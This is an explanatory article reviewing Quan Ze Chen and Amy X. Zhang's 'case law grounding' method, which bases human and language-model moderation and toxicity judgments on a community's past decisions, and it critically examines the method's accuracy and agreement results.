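# Case Law Grounding: Quan Ze Chen and Amy X. Zhang on Using Precedents to Align Human and AI Judgments

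## What is case law grounding, and how does it turn past decisions into a new one?

Case law grounding (CLG) is a method for deciding contested questions, such as whether an online comment is toxic or breaks a community's norms, by basing each new decision on the community's earlier decisions in similar cases. The name comes from case law, the past court rulings that judges in some legal systems follow alongside written statutes. Quan Ze Chen and Amy X. Zhang, computer scientists at the University of Washington, devised the method. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes one version for human decision-makers and another for AI language models.

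Suppose an online gaming community has a rule against advertising, and someone posts a comment inviting readers to a Discord server (a chat group) for players of the game Roblox. This may not be an advertisement, since the server is free and the writer may only want people to play with. But the moderators may be tired of people using their forum to build an audience elsewhere. One moderator keeps the comment, another removes it, and both can cite the same rule. It would help them to know what the community did with the last few comments like it.

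### The trouble with written rules

Concepts like "toxic", "acceptable" and "off topic" are socially constructed, meaning that a group's shared norms determine what they cover, and this may differ from one group to another. Most groups write their norms down and consult the text when they need to make a decision. Chen and Zhang call this constitutional grounding, whether the text is a forum's rules or the principles that an AI company gives its chatbot.

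Short rules leave edge cases to readers, who judge them differently. Moderators also use unwritten criteria, partly because people who write rules leave out what seems like common sense to them. A newcomer or language model given only the written rules can follow them faithfully and still reach a different decision than the community would.

Writing more rules to fix this can make them harder to follow, and it doesn't guarantee good sense in an unusual case. Chen and Zhang point to Wikipedia, where the mass of policy pages makes it hard for newcomers to contribute, and to crowd annotators (people paid to label data online), who may overlook guidelines when there are too many, so that their decisions drift away from the text. Facebook, whose leaked internal moderation manuals ran to more than 1,400 pages across more than 100 documents, had to reinstate the historic photograph of a girl burned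 by napalm after a public outcry over its removal.

In the 2025 version of *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang warn that detailed rubrics can also be self-defeating for subjective concepts, because they require the criteria that the researcher set out to discover. If a researcher wants to know what people find toxic but first gives them a detailed definition of toxicity, their answers will mostly reflect the definition.

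This shows that rules are incomplete, but not that past cases do better. The contrast between rules and cases is also less sharp than it sounds, because long moderation manuals already contain plenty of examples, and some Reddit communities include examples in their guidelines too. But people who write manuals have to pick examples before they know what the hard comments will look like, while CLG looks them up after a new comment arrives, so it can match even an odd comment with the closest of the community's past decisions.

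### Where the idea came from

Both researchers had worked on parts of this problem before. In 2020, Zhang and Jenny Fan proposed digital juries, in which community members decide moderation cases together. That year Zhang, Grant Hugh and Michael Bernstein also presented PolicyKit, software that lets an online community write its governance rules as code. A jury makes a decision more legitimate, but nobody can convene one for every comment. Code takes little effort to run, though it needs exact definitions. Chen's earlier work was on crowd annotation. Goldilocks, which Chen built with Daniel Weld and Zhang in 2021, gave annotators earlier items as reference points on a subjective scale. Judgment Sieve, by Chen and Zhang in 2023, separately addressed two reasons a group's ratings vary, ambiguity in the item and real disagreement among the people. CLG combines these ideas, since a jury can settle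 a hard case once and moderators can then reuse the verdict.

In their 2023 paper, subtitled "Aligning Judgments of Humans and AI on Socially-Constructed Concepts," Chen and Zhang used two test tasks. In one, people decide who is at fault in personal quarrels that users post to r/AmItheAsshole, a community on the discussion site Reddit. In the other, they decide whether a Reddit comment should stay up. Chen and Zhang hired 156 people for these tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

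Chen and Zhang later rewrote the paper. An intermediate draft had a longer discussion and another test, and the Collective Intelligence Conference published the final text in August 2025 with the new subtitle "Using Precedents to Align Decision-Making for Humans and AI". For the rewrite, they kept the moderation task but replaced the task about quarrels with one in which people rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. They also used newer language models and recruited people closer to the groups whose decisions they were trying to match: 35 Reddit users who frequented the communities, and 60 crowd workers sorted by their experience of toxic content. The procedure hardly changed. In both papers, they test whether it brings decisions closer to the ones a community actually made. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues extend the use of cases to AI policy.

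### What the method takes from law, and what it drops

Lawyers call the practice of standing by earlier decisions *stare decisis*. People expect similar cases to end in similar ways, and they think a system unfair when that doesn't happen. The practice also narrows the question a judge has to answer. People interpret abstract phrases like "no advertising" in widely different ways, but under stare decisis the judge can ask whether a comment is like one the community has already ruled on.

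Chen and Zhang also borrow the practice of citation from law. A lawyer who relies on an earlier ruling names it, so anyone who doubts the argument can look up that ruling and the rulings behind it. CLG likewise records the past cases that the decision-maker relied on. A user whose comment is removed can then object that the precedent wasn't much like the comment, or that the community decided the earlier case wrongly. The user would have far fewer specifics to challenge if the moderator cited only "rule 4."

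CLG leaves out much of the legal process because judges have years of training and spend a lot of time on each case, while moderators have a queue to get through. The decision-maker marks a past case as applicable without having to explain why or write an opinion. Nobody argues the other side, and there is no court of appeal. The prototypes also have no way to overturn a past decision the community regrets, though Chen and Zhang suggest adding a switch for flagging one.

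The missing reasons seem the most serious of these losses. In law, a precedent binds through its reasoning, which later judges use to work out how widely it applies. A CLG precedent is only a text and an outcome. Lawyers can also *distinguish* a past case by arguing that it looks similar but differs on the point that mattered, so its outcome should not carry over. A CLG decision-maker can only set such a case aside, along with cases the search turned up by accident. Chen and Zhang concede that this makes it hard to notice when a community has no adequate precedent for a new comment.

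### From old cases to a new decision

In case-based reasoning, an approach from classical AI, a program retrieves similar past problems, reuses their solutions, revises whatever fails and retains the result for next time. CLG resembles the first two steps, with a person or a language model choosing which of the retrieved cases to reuse.

Retrieval depends on text embeddings. An embedding model turns each comment into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The rewritten version uses an off-the-shelf model from OpenAI, text-embedding-3-large. To compare the new comment with an old one, the program takes their two lists, *a* and *b*, and computes

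cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' lengths, so only direction matters. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and it shrinks as they diverge. The program ranks the past cases by this number and keeps the *k* highest, where *k* is the retrieval window. A small window can miss the case that would have settled the matter, and a large one makes more work. In the later experiments, Chen and Zhang had people judge 15 retrieved cases for each new one, then calculated what windows of 1, 3, 5 and 10 would have given.

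Whole-text similarity only roughly matches the kind of relevance a lawyer looks for. Two comments can score as similar because both mention the same game, while a more relevant case ranks lower because its incidental details differ. In 2023, Chen and Zhang outlined a fix in which the decision-maker would supply contrasting examples of the relevant feature, and the program would compare cases on that feature alone. The prototypes, however, rank cases by whole-text similarity.

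Next, the decision-maker marks each retrieved case as "precedent" or "doesn't apply". A past case is a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same outcome. It doesn't apply if it differs in some critical respect, so that the argument for the old decision would not carry over. Marking a case "doesn't apply" does not imply the opposite outcome. In Chen and Zhang's example, the argument may change when a legal case involves a minor instead of an adult, but the court may still reach the same result.

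The hope is that people can compare two cases more objectively than they can judge one outright, but this is open to doubt. Chen and Zhang describe a precedent as a case on the same side of the decision boundary as the new one, and it is hard to know which side a comment is on without having partly decided the case already. The decision-maker can also see how each old case was decided, so somebody who wants to keep the Roblox invitation can mark the cases that ended in "keep".

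After the marking, the program adopts the most common outcome among the marked cases as the new decision. Toxicity ratings work the same way, with five possible outcomes instead of two. Marked ratings of 1, 1, 4 and 5 give a 1, although their average is 2.75. The precedents are binding, meaning the decision-maker gets no separate final say. The experiments also looked at whether that matters.

If two outcomes tie, the program follows the nearest marked case that has one of those outcomes. If the decision-maker marks no cases, Chen and Zhang's procedure uses the most common outcome among all the retrieved cases. One could instead use the outcome of the nearest retrieved case, which can give the opposite answer.

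### A worked example

Suppose, again as an invented example, that the search for precedents on the Roblox invitation returns five old comments, nearest first:

1. An invitation to a Discord server for another game, in reply to someone looking for teammates. The moderators chose keep.
2. A link to a shop that sells items for use in games. Remove.
3. The same link to a video channel, pasted under a dozen discussions. Remove.
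4. A pointer to a free fan forum, in answer to a question. Keep.
5. An invitation to a players' chat group, under a discussion of something else. Remove.

A nearest-neighbour vote (kNN) counts every retrieved case and gives "remove" by 3 to 2. A moderator judging which cases apply would mark the second and third comments "doesn't apply", because they look like selling and spamming. The remaining three all point readers to a free place for players to talk, and the answer changes to "keep" by 2 to 1.

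A stricter moderator might mark only the first and second cases as similar. Their decisions tie, and the nearer case, the first, breaks the tie, so the answer is keep. A moderator who finds none of the five similar enough uses the fallback. The vote of all five gives remove, while following the nearest case alone would give keep.

Only the marks changed in this example, while the retrieved cases stayed the same. Two moderators who see the same five comments can still reach different decisions under CLG, but each leaves a record that shows where they disagreed. Here they would be arguing about whether a link to a shop is similar to an invitation to a chat group, which is easier to debate than the meaning of "advertising".

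### People and language models as decision-makers

For human decision-makers, Chen and Zhang built a web page that shows the instructions and the new case, with the retrieved cases listed alongside. Each retrieved case has two buttons under it, one for "precedent" and one for "doesn't apply". A second version, for people working from rules, replaces the retrieved cases with the community's guidelines and a checkbox for each rule, so people can tick the ones they applied.

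In the language-model version, the model marks which past cases are relevant. The rewritten version uses OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview. The model receives general instructions, which say that it is helping a moderator, and worked examples of how to compare cases step by step. Each question then contains the new comment, one past comment and the moderator's decision on that past comment. The model must answer "relevant" or "not relevant". With a window of 15, a single decision requires fifteen such questions. An ordinary program then counts the outcomes of the relevant cases.

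In the 2023 version, Chen and Zhang put all the retrieved cases into one prompt, and the model compared them, counted the outcomes and produced the final decision itself. Nothing ensured that the decision matched the count. Moving the count outside the model ensures that they match, and lets anyone with the list of relevant cases work out the decision by hand.

However, the model and the human participants get slightly different tests. The definition of a precedent requires "substantially similar" circumstances, while the model's instructions call a decision relevant if the new comment shows "some similarities" to the old one, which seems easier to meet. A model that takes the instruction literally could mark nearly every past decision as relevant, and its decisions would then be close to a plain nearest-neighbour vote.

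### The costs

Reading precedents takes time. Someone who applies a rule reads the rule and the comment, while someone who uses CLG with the full window reads up to 15 old comments for every new one. In the later human experiments, Chen and Zhang gave each participant ten cases to judge, so those in the CLG group had 150 past cases to read in a session of 30 to 45 minutes. That allows 12 to 18 seconds for each past case, not counting the time needed for the new ones. A smaller window would reduce the reading but might leave out a useful precedent. A language model needs extra computation to process the precedents.

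The reading is often unpleasant too. The nearest neighbours of an abusive comment tend to be other abusive comments, so a moderator who might have removed one insult at a glance now has to read a page of them. The community had removed some of those comments so that people would not have to see them.

CLG also raises a privacy concern for the people who wrote the old posts. They wrote for a particular discussion, perhaps years ago, and may now regret what they said. CLG can show a post to strangers every time a similar case comes up, and a post that makes a good precedent will come up often. If a language model does the marking, moderators can skip most of the reading, but the model still has to process the old posts, and anyone checking a decision still has to look at them.

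## Do precedents bring decisions closer to a community's own?

These drawbacks are justified only if precedents bring decisions closer to a community's own. Chen and Zhang measure this as accuracy, the share of decisions that match the ground truth, which is what the community decided in each case. Accuracy therefore depends only on agreement with the community, even when the community made a mistake or the moderator had good reasons to disagree.

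### The 2023 study

In the first study, Chen and Zhang gave people either a community's written rules or a list of similar past cases. One task used quarrels posted to r/AmItheAsshole, with the verdict users had voted for as the ground truth. Chen and Zhang kept only posts with a clear verdict, "asshole" or "not the asshole", and shortened long ones to ten sentences. The other task used comments that moderators of various subreddits (Reddit's separate communities) had kept or removed. These came from NormVio, a public dataset of comments that may have broken a community's norms.

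Each task had 48 hard cases. In a random sample, many comments would have neighbours that mostly received the same decision, so a nearest-neighbour vote would usually be right. Chen and Zhang therefore picked cases on which the vote was right no more than half of the time, whether it counted only the nearest case or the nearest ten.

The 156 Mechanical Turk workers were based in the United States and had good approval records, but they didn't have to belong to the communities whose decisions they were trying to match. Each worker judged six cases per task, and five workers judged each case under each method.

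Workers matched the community's verdict on 49.6% of the quarrels when they had the rules and 59.2% when they had precedents. In moderation, the figures were 50.8% and 61.7%. Both tasks had two possible answers, so workers with the rules did about as well as chance. Each percentage covers 240 decisions (40 workers with six cases each), so workers with precedents made 23 more decisions that matched the community's on the quarrels and 26 more in moderation.

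The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. It was 0.063 for the quarrels and 0.027 for moderation, so only the moderation result is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Even that result is fragile, because running two tests raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The simplest way to allow for this, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The moderation result just misses the corrected threshold of 0.025.

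The automated version used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, which did far better than the workers. On the quarrels, its score rose from 62.5% with rules to 87.5% with precedents. In moderation, it rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, or 45 of the 48 comments, although a simple count of their neighbours would have got at least half of them wrong.

The model may have been very good at choosing precedents. Another explanation, which Chen and Zhang suggest, is that its training data already included material from these communities, since the posts and comments were public before its training cutoff. They don't expect the data to have included the decisions themselves. That assumption seems safer for moderation than for the quarrels, where users wrote their verdicts in the replies. The model also made the final decision in this version, so it could use anything it had retained from training.

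Memory would presumably help the model with either method, so it doesn't easily explain why precedents performed better than rules. But it does make the high scores a poor guide to how the model would handle new comments.

Chen and Zhang also tried to improve the prompts by replacing their two fixed worked examples with ones based on the workers' own choices. Over five runs, the precedent version did about as well as before or slightly better, while the rules version got worse. They suspect that people and models use different criteria for whether a rule "applies". A person may tick a rule because it decided their answer, while a model may cite one to justify an answer it has already produced.

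### The 2025 study

For the 2025 paper, Chen and Zhang drew cases at random instead of looking for hard ones, as they had before. They also tested the method on particular groups, including three subreddits, r/Coronavirus, r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole. For r/AmItheAsshole, participants now judged whether a comment should stay up instead of judging the quarrels, and the ground truth was the moderators' decision instead of the users' vote. The 35 Reddit users did the moderation task.

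The other two groups came from an existing dataset in which crowd workers had rated social media posts for toxicity. One group had seen toxic posts but never been targeted by them, and the other had been targeted. Chen and Zhang chose these groups because earlier research had found large differences between them. The ground truth was each group's average rating of a post, rounded to a whole number. The 60 crowd workers with matching experiences came from Prolific, another marketplace for online studies.

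For moderation, the rules were each subreddit's published guidelines. Chen and Zhang spot-checked archived copies to make sure moderators hadn't added or dropped rules during the period the comments came from. For toxicity, they adapted the original raters' instructions and used the same list for both groups. When working with precedents, people and the model (now GPT-4 Turbo) both had the full window of 15 cases.

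The table gives the gain in accuracy from using precedents instead of rules, in percentage points.

| Group | Task | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | Toxicity rating | 16.7 (p < 0.05) | 23.6 (p < 0.05) |
| Had been a target of toxic posts | Toxicity rating | 19.1 (p < 0.05) | 20.8 (p < 0.05) |
| r/Coronavirus | Comment moderation | 23.3 (p < 0.05) | 23.9 (p < 0.05) |
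| r/Games | Comment moderation | 16.0 (p < 0.05) | 32.9 (p < 0.05) |
| r/AmItheAsshole | Comment moderation | 3.3 (p > 0.05) | 10.6 (p > 0.05) |

An early draft of the rewritten paper has nearly the same gains for people and includes the accuracies behind them. In r/Coronavirus, people scored 66.7% with rules and 90.0% with precedents. In r/Games, they went from 73.3% to 89.3%. Those rating toxicity for the group that had been targets went from 29.3% to 49.0%, so precedents helped a lot but still left them wrong about half the time. This is partly because the toxicity task is harder to score well on, since it has five possible answers and a rating of 3 counts as wrong if the group gave 4.

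People and the model were about equally good at picking precedents. In the same draft, Chen and Zhang found no significant difference between them in any group, but they had so few cases that they could easily have missed a modest one.

### Why r/AmItheAsshole was different

Chen and Zhang give two different explanations for the weak result in r/AmItheAsshole. The first, in the intermediate draft, is that some people discuss quarrels in great detail, and a long comment gives the search more chances to match on something irrelevant. Even when an old comment is relevant, the moderators may have removed it because of some other detail. Chen and Zhang point out that people did better in this subreddit when they read the old cases and then made up their own minds, as one would expect if the old outcomes were misleading.

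The second explanation is that there were too few cases. The intermediate draft includes a further test of the model alone on a larger set of cases that no participant had judged. The gain in r/AmItheAsshole was 13.3 points, not much more than before, but with more cases it was significant (p = 0.0047). Precedents also did better by 9.2 points in r/Coronavirus (p = 0.0418), by 30.0 in r/Games (p < 0.00001), and by 20.7 and 24.8 on toxicity.

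Chen and Zhang write that precedents did better in all six groups of this test, but they report only five results. The missing one is probably for a third group of toxicity raters, people who had never seen toxic posts. The early draft lists a third toxicity result, 42.4% with precedents and 28.8% with rules.

Both accounts could be true. The larger test is good evidence that precedents can work in r/AmItheAsshole, at least for a model. But Chen and Zhang didn't repeat the human test with more cases, and a gain of 3.3 points would be small even if it were statistically significant.

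The model's large gain in r/Games may be due as much to a bad score with rules as to a good one with precedents. The subreddit has 27 long rules, and the model had to assess all of them in one answer before making its decision. With so many rules, it could easily lose track of some or wrongly conclude that a harmless comment broke one.

The accuracies in the early draft fit this explanation. In r/Games, with rules, the model scored 57.1% on the larger set, its worst result in the three subreddits, while people scored 73.3%, their best. With precedents, the model scored 87.1% and people 89.3%. The comparison is rough because the model and the people judged different sets of comments, but it suggests that the rules were more useful than the model's score implies.

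The model also received precedents in a more convenient form than the rules, one short question at a time. Asking it about each of the 27 rules separately would have made the comparison fairer.

### What choosing precedents adds

A nearest-neighbour vote doesn't involve choosing precedents, and it did about as well as CLG in the later experiments. In the early draft, Chen and Zhang report no significant difference between the vote and using precedents chosen by people, and little, if any, benefit from the model's choices. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from having similar past decisions available, and that improving the collection of cases might help more than improving how precedents are chosen.

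Chen and Zhang do see signs that having people choose the precedents helps when the search returns irrelevant cases, though such failures were rare. Accuracy dips in r/Coronavirus when the window is three cases and in r/Games when it is ten, probably because some irrelevant cases got in. Accuracy seems to suffer less at those points when people choose, since they can set such cases aside.

In 2023, Chen and Zhang compared choosing with the vote on cases they had picked because the vote did badly on them. Workers with precedents scored around 60% on these cases, while the vote scored at most 50%. The selection favoured choosing, but the results do suggest that a person can correct some decisions when the neighbours point to the wrong answer. A random sample contains fewer such decisions, which would explain why the advantage was too small to detect in 2025.

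The same selection makes the 2023 comparison more impressive, because precedents beat rules on cases where the nearest past decisions were unusually bad guides.

A community that only wants accuracy might therefore reasonably start with the vote. Moderators could then skip most of the reading and concentrate on cases where the vote is not unanimous. Having them mark precedents every time would need another justification, such as the record it leaves for anyone who wants to challenge the decision.

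The evidence on how many cases to retrieve is also mixed. The abstract of the 2025 paper describes larger retrieval windows as beneficial, but in the text Chen and Zhang find no consistent relation between window size and accuracy. In the drafts, accuracy often fluctuates at small windows and then levels off. For r/AmItheAsshole, it rises and then falls. For the group that had been targets of toxicity, it is highest with a single retrieved case and declines as more are added.

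With a single case, the program adopts that case's outcome whether or not the decision-maker marks it as a precedent. So the best version of CLG for this group copied the rating of the most similar post.

Both toxicity groups had the same posts and the same retrieved neighbours, and only the ratings differed, so the posts can't be the reason. Chen and Zhang suggest that people who have been targets are more sensitive to context, so their rating of one post carries over only to very similar posts.

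The results for smaller windows are also less direct than they seem, because everyone had read all 15 cases. Someone who had seen only three might have marked them differently, because they couldn't have compared them with better matches further down the list.

Chen and Zhang worry that a community using CLG wouldn't know which window works best for it, because it wouldn't have the right answers to check against. It seems a community could fix this by hiding some of its past decisions, predicting them from the rest with different windows, and seeing which window does best. That would be a lot of work for people, but not for a language model or a plain vote.

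### An uneven contest with rules

The strong performance of a plain vote points to a problem with the main comparison. The outcomes attached to precedents come from the same source as the ground truth. In r/Games, for instance, the moderators who decided the precedents belong to the same community as those whose decisions count as correct. Anyone who reads 15 of those decisions learns something about the moderators' strictness that isn't in the written rules, even if none of the cases is a good match.

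The problem is clearest for toxicity. The model had the same rules and instructions for both groups, with nothing to indicate whose ratings it should match. If one group rated a post 2 and the other rated it 4, a single answer based on the rules had to be wrong for at least one of them. With precedents, the model could get both right, because each group's precedents included that group's past ratings.

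The ground truth was also an average, and averages seldom reach the ends of a scale. A group's rating only rounds to 5 if nearly everyone finds the post extremely toxic. People who see the group's past ratings can learn this, but people with only the rules may give a 5 to any post that seems very bad. Some of the gain on toxicity could come from learning how the scale works rather than from comparing cases.

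It is fair for CLG to use a community's past decisions, because many communities have records of them and the method is built around them. But the experiments compare people who have evidence of what the community decided with people who have none, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from reasoning from similar cases and how much comes from the extra information. A better test would also give the people working from rules some past decisions, perhaps 15 picked at random. Another would let someone study the old decisions and rewrite the rules before people use them.

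### Small samples and older models

Some groups in the 2025 study had only 10 to 30 judged cases. In a set of ten, one unusual comment can change the accuracy by ten points, however many people judge it. For r/Coronavirus, the model's gain was 23.9 points in the main test but 9.2 on the larger set, which shows how unstable such figures can be.

Chen and Zhang report no correction for running many tests. Multiple testing can't explain the overall pattern, because all ten differences in the table favour precedents and eight are significant. It is a bigger concern for claims about a single group. A Bonferroni correction across the five printed results of the larger test lowers the significance threshold to 0.01. The gain in r/AmItheAsshole is still significant at that threshold, but the gain in r/Coronavirus isn't.

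GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo are also several generations old, and no one seems to have published a replication of these experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. A newer model would probably handle 27 long rules better, which could shrink the gap in r/Games. It would have less room to improve on toxicity, where the rules don't describe how the two groups differ.

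## Do precedents make different judges agree?

Accuracy compares each decision with the community's own. Consistency is how often different judges reach the same decision in the same case, whether or not the community would agree. It matters to users because they don't want a comment's removal to depend on which moderator is on duty. Chen and Zhang also point out that a community mostly needs new decisions for cases it hasn't decided yet. Those cases have no community decision to measure accuracy against, but it's still possible to check whether several judges agree.

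Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Five moderators who remove every comment agree perfectly, but they remove many that the community would have kept. Modestly accurate judges may also disagree often. Two people who are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and who make their mistakes independently, agree only 52% of the time.

In practice, AI judges can also come to agree more with each other without detectably agreeing more with people, as Han and Kim (2026) found in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Five language models graded news summaries against written criteria, and an AI editor then rewrote the criteria the models disagreed about most. Agreement among the five rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, of medical conversations and chat dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly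 improved.

### How to measure agreement

Two moderators who toss coins agree half the time, so a raw percentage makes agreement look better than it is. In 2023, Chen and Zhang used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of judges who gave the same answer, averaged over the cases. Chance agreement is how often two answers drawn at random from all the answers would match. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the judges agreed only as often as expected by chance.

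As an invented example, suppose five moderators, who form ten pairs, vote on whether to keep each of six comments. All ten pairs agree when the vote is unanimous, six agree when it splits 4 to 1, and four agree when it splits 3 to 2. If each result occurs twice, observed agreement is (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.667. If half of the 30 votes are "keep", chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.667 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.33.

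If all six comments split 3 to 2, observed agreement falls to 0.4 and kappa to −0.2. The moderators are then as divided as five people can be over two options, which doesn't require anyone to disagree on purpose. With five judges, kappa can't go below −0.25, so even a slightly negative value means a lot of disagreement.

### Agreement on decisions

The batches in the 2023 study were the same size as in this example. The table gives the median kappas for the decisions and for the workers' choices of which rules or precedents applied.

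| Task | What the workers judged | With rules | With precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels | Who was at fault | −0.132 | 0.131 |
| Moderation | Keep or remove | −0.105 | 0.328 |
| Quarrels | Which rules or precedents applied | −0.128 | −0.042 |
| Moderation | Which rules or precedents applied | −0.097 | −0.067 |

Workers with precedents agreed with each other more on the decisions in both tasks. If the votes were evenly divided between the two answers, the kappa of −0.105 with rules means that two workers judging the same comment agreed about 45% of the time, and the kappa of 0.328 with precedents means they agreed about 66% of the time. On the quarrels, the same calculation gives 43% with rules and 57% with precedents. This is a clear improvement, but two moderators with precedents would still disagree on about one comment in three.

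Chen and Zhang give p-values for accuracy but not for agreement. Kappa is noisy with only six cases, and five people deciding by coin toss would routinely score 0.13 above or below zero. The median over eight batches is steadier, so luck alone probably doesn't explain gains of this size in both tasks. A bigger limitation is that these were hard cases, because people using rules would presumably agree more on ordinary comments, leaving less room for precedents to improve agreement.

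### Agreement on reasons

Agreement about which rules or precedents applied was below zero in every condition, though slightly closer to zero for precedents. Chen and Zhang suggest three reasons. Workers had to decide for themselves how relevant a rule must be before it "applies", communities have different numbers of rules, and going through a list takes many more judgments than giving one answer, so there is more room to differ. The first two apply mainly to rules. The third isn't very convincing, because kappa averages over the judgments, and a longer list doesn't by itself lower that average, even though it makes two people less likely to match on every item.

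Kappa can, however, understate this sort of agreement. *Privacy Washing* (2026) describes the problem in a panel of three language models that looked for contradictions in privacy policies. Only about 11% of the labels were positive, so the models would often have agreed by chance that there was no contradiction. This lowered kappa to 0.48 on one dataset and 0.57 on another.

Something similar may have happened with the workers. If two people each tick one rule out of ten, and they pick different rules, they still agree about the other eight, so their observed agreement is 0.8. But chance agreement is 0.82, because both leave most rules unticked, so kappa is −0.11. Kappa can therefore be negative even when people largely agree about which rules are irrelevant. That agreement is less reassuring for a user who wants to know which rule they broke, since the two people gave completely different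 answers.

Workers can agree more on decisions without agreeing on the precedents behind them, because the agreement can come from the search results rather than from the judges. Suppose a search returns ten old comments, eight of which moderators removed. Someone who marks three of the ten at random will get a majority for "remove" 93% of the time, and two people doing this will reach the same decision 88% of the time without comparing any precedent to the new case.

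### Can anyone audit the decisions?

In the 2023 paper, Chen and Zhang claim that CLG provides "auditable rationales". They argue that when a moderator cites a rule, it can be unclear how the rules combined to produce the decision, or whether an uncited rule could have changed it. Under CLG, a cited precedent can have its own record. If it was decided using CLG, it would cite further precedents, and if a jury decided it, it could come with a record of the votes.

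The record does make the count auditable, since anyone can repeat it, while no calculation connects a ticked rule to a decision.

Workers agreed on the marks no more than chance would predict, which makes it harder to call the marks a rationale. Another moderator might well have reached the same decision from a different list of precedents. A user could then show that one precedent was a poor match without changing the decision.

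The disagreement may be harmless if several old cases would serve equally well, or if some workers mark more cases than others. Judges in a court can also support the same verdict for different reasons. To find out whether the disagreement matters, someone would have to ask the workers why they chose each precedent, but CLG skips that step to save time.

Low agreement may also help explain why the workers' choices did little to improve the model's prompts. For each worked example, Chen and Zhang used the two rules or precedents that the five workers had picked most often. If those picks were close to random, they gave the model little useful information.

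### Should precedents be binding?

In both studies, people also gave their own final decision after going through the precedents. This decision isn't part of CLG, but it makes it possible to compare binding precedents with precedents that serve only as examples, with the same people judging the same cases.

In 2023, the workers' own decisions matched the community's 53.7% of the time on the quarrels and 47.9% in moderation. The decisions computed from their marks matched 59.2% and 61.7% of the time. Workers also agreed with each other much less than when precedents were binding. Chen and Zhang conclude that showing people similar cases as examples isn't enough.

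The moderation gap is 33 of the 240 decisions, so the worker's own answer was the opposite of the one computed from their marks at least 33 times. This is some evidence against the worry that people decide first and then mark whichever cases support them. Workers who always did that would have got the same answer both ways. The gap also fits the idea that comparing two cases is easier than judging one outright, since the workers' comparisons led to better decisions than their own verdicts did. But it is a problem for the claim about rationales, because for those decisions the official record would give as reasons precedents chosen by a worker who disagreed with the outcome.

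The 2025 results are less clear. In the four groups where binding precedents beat rules, people's own decisions after reading the precedents were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. But on r/AmItheAsshole, their own decisions beat rules by 20.0 points (p = 0.020), compared with 3.3 points for binding precedents.

Chen and Zhang take the results in the four groups as support for binding precedents, but the comparison is indirect. One method can differ significantly from rules while another doesn't, even when the two methods don't differ significantly from each other. This happens easily in small samples. A direct comparison would be better. The data allow one, since the same people made both kinds of decision, but the 2025 paper doesn't report it.

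On r/AmItheAsshole, binding seems to have made people 16.7 points less accurate. Misleading search results may have caused this, though the 2023 cases also had misleading neighbours and binding helped there. The 2023 workers were mostly judging for communities they may not have known, while the people in 2025 frequented the subreddit and could draw on their own experience of it. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the participants from r/Games and r/Coronavirus were regulars too. A community could test this itself by letting moderators overrule the precedents and recording how those decisions fare on appeal.

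### How much agreement is built in?

Binding precedents raise agreement partly by design. Everyone who judges a comment sees the same past cases and marks some of them, and a fixed formula turns those marks into a decision. Two people can mark quite different cases and still reach the same decision, as long as the most common outcome among their marked cases is the same.

In the extreme case, a nearest-neighbour vote gives every judge the same answer, so agreement is perfect even on the 2023 cases, which Chen and Zhang had picked because the vote did badly on them.

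Chen and Zhang acknowledge that the effect of binding is unsurprising, but they say that removing personal variation is the purpose, because a judge's own subjectivity shouldn't affect how they apply the precedents. This is a reasonable goal for a moderation system, and courts follow precedent partly for the same reason. But a high kappa may then only reflect how little freedom the judges had. The judges' own decisions, on which they agreed much less, are a better test of whether precedents give people a shared understanding of a community's norms.

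The comparison with rules is also uneven, because workers with rules always gave their own final decision. Chen and Zhang say they couldn't compute one from the ticked rules without knowing how a worker had applied them. For moderation, they could have tried a simple formula, such as removing any comment for which the worker ticked a rule that prohibits something. That might have raised agreement too, but probably not by much if workers disagreed about which rules applied.

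Researchers could use the existing data to estimate how much of the agreement comes from the procedure. They would replace each worker's marks with the same number of random ones, recompute the decisions and measure how much agreement remains.

Some disagreement is also worth keeping. In the 2025 paper, Chen and Zhang note that conflicting precedents can mean the past cases don't settle the new one, and suggest that a jury or further deliberation could resolve them. A formula that always produces an answer can hide the cases that need this attention.

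### Later studies and language models

The 2025 paper still presents consistency as a reason to use precedents, but it reports no agreement statistic. Chen and Zhang aimed to have three people judge each batch of moderation cases under each method, so they could probably have calculated one. The only evidence on agreement therefore comes from the 2023 workers, who judged unusually hard cases.

Both studies used a single language model for the automated decisions, so they don't show whether different models would agree when given the same precedents. In 2025, Chen and Zhang also didn't test the model with non-binding precedents, because they couldn't fit all the precedents into its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. This is a little surprising, since the 2023 version put all the retrieved cases into one prompt. Fifteen Reddit comments should fit in the context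 window of current models.

Precedents have room to improve on written rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models to check AI responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, a detailed document on how the company's models should behave. The three reached a kappa of 0.42, and each pair agreed about 70% of the time. Much of the disagreement arose because the models interpreted the same principles differently.

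These differences could greatly change the overall result. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models behaved most differently, all five failed the check 9.7% of the time if a majority of the judges had to object, but 49.4% of the time if one objection was enough. Giving the same judges past rulings along with the document would be a natural test of CLG.

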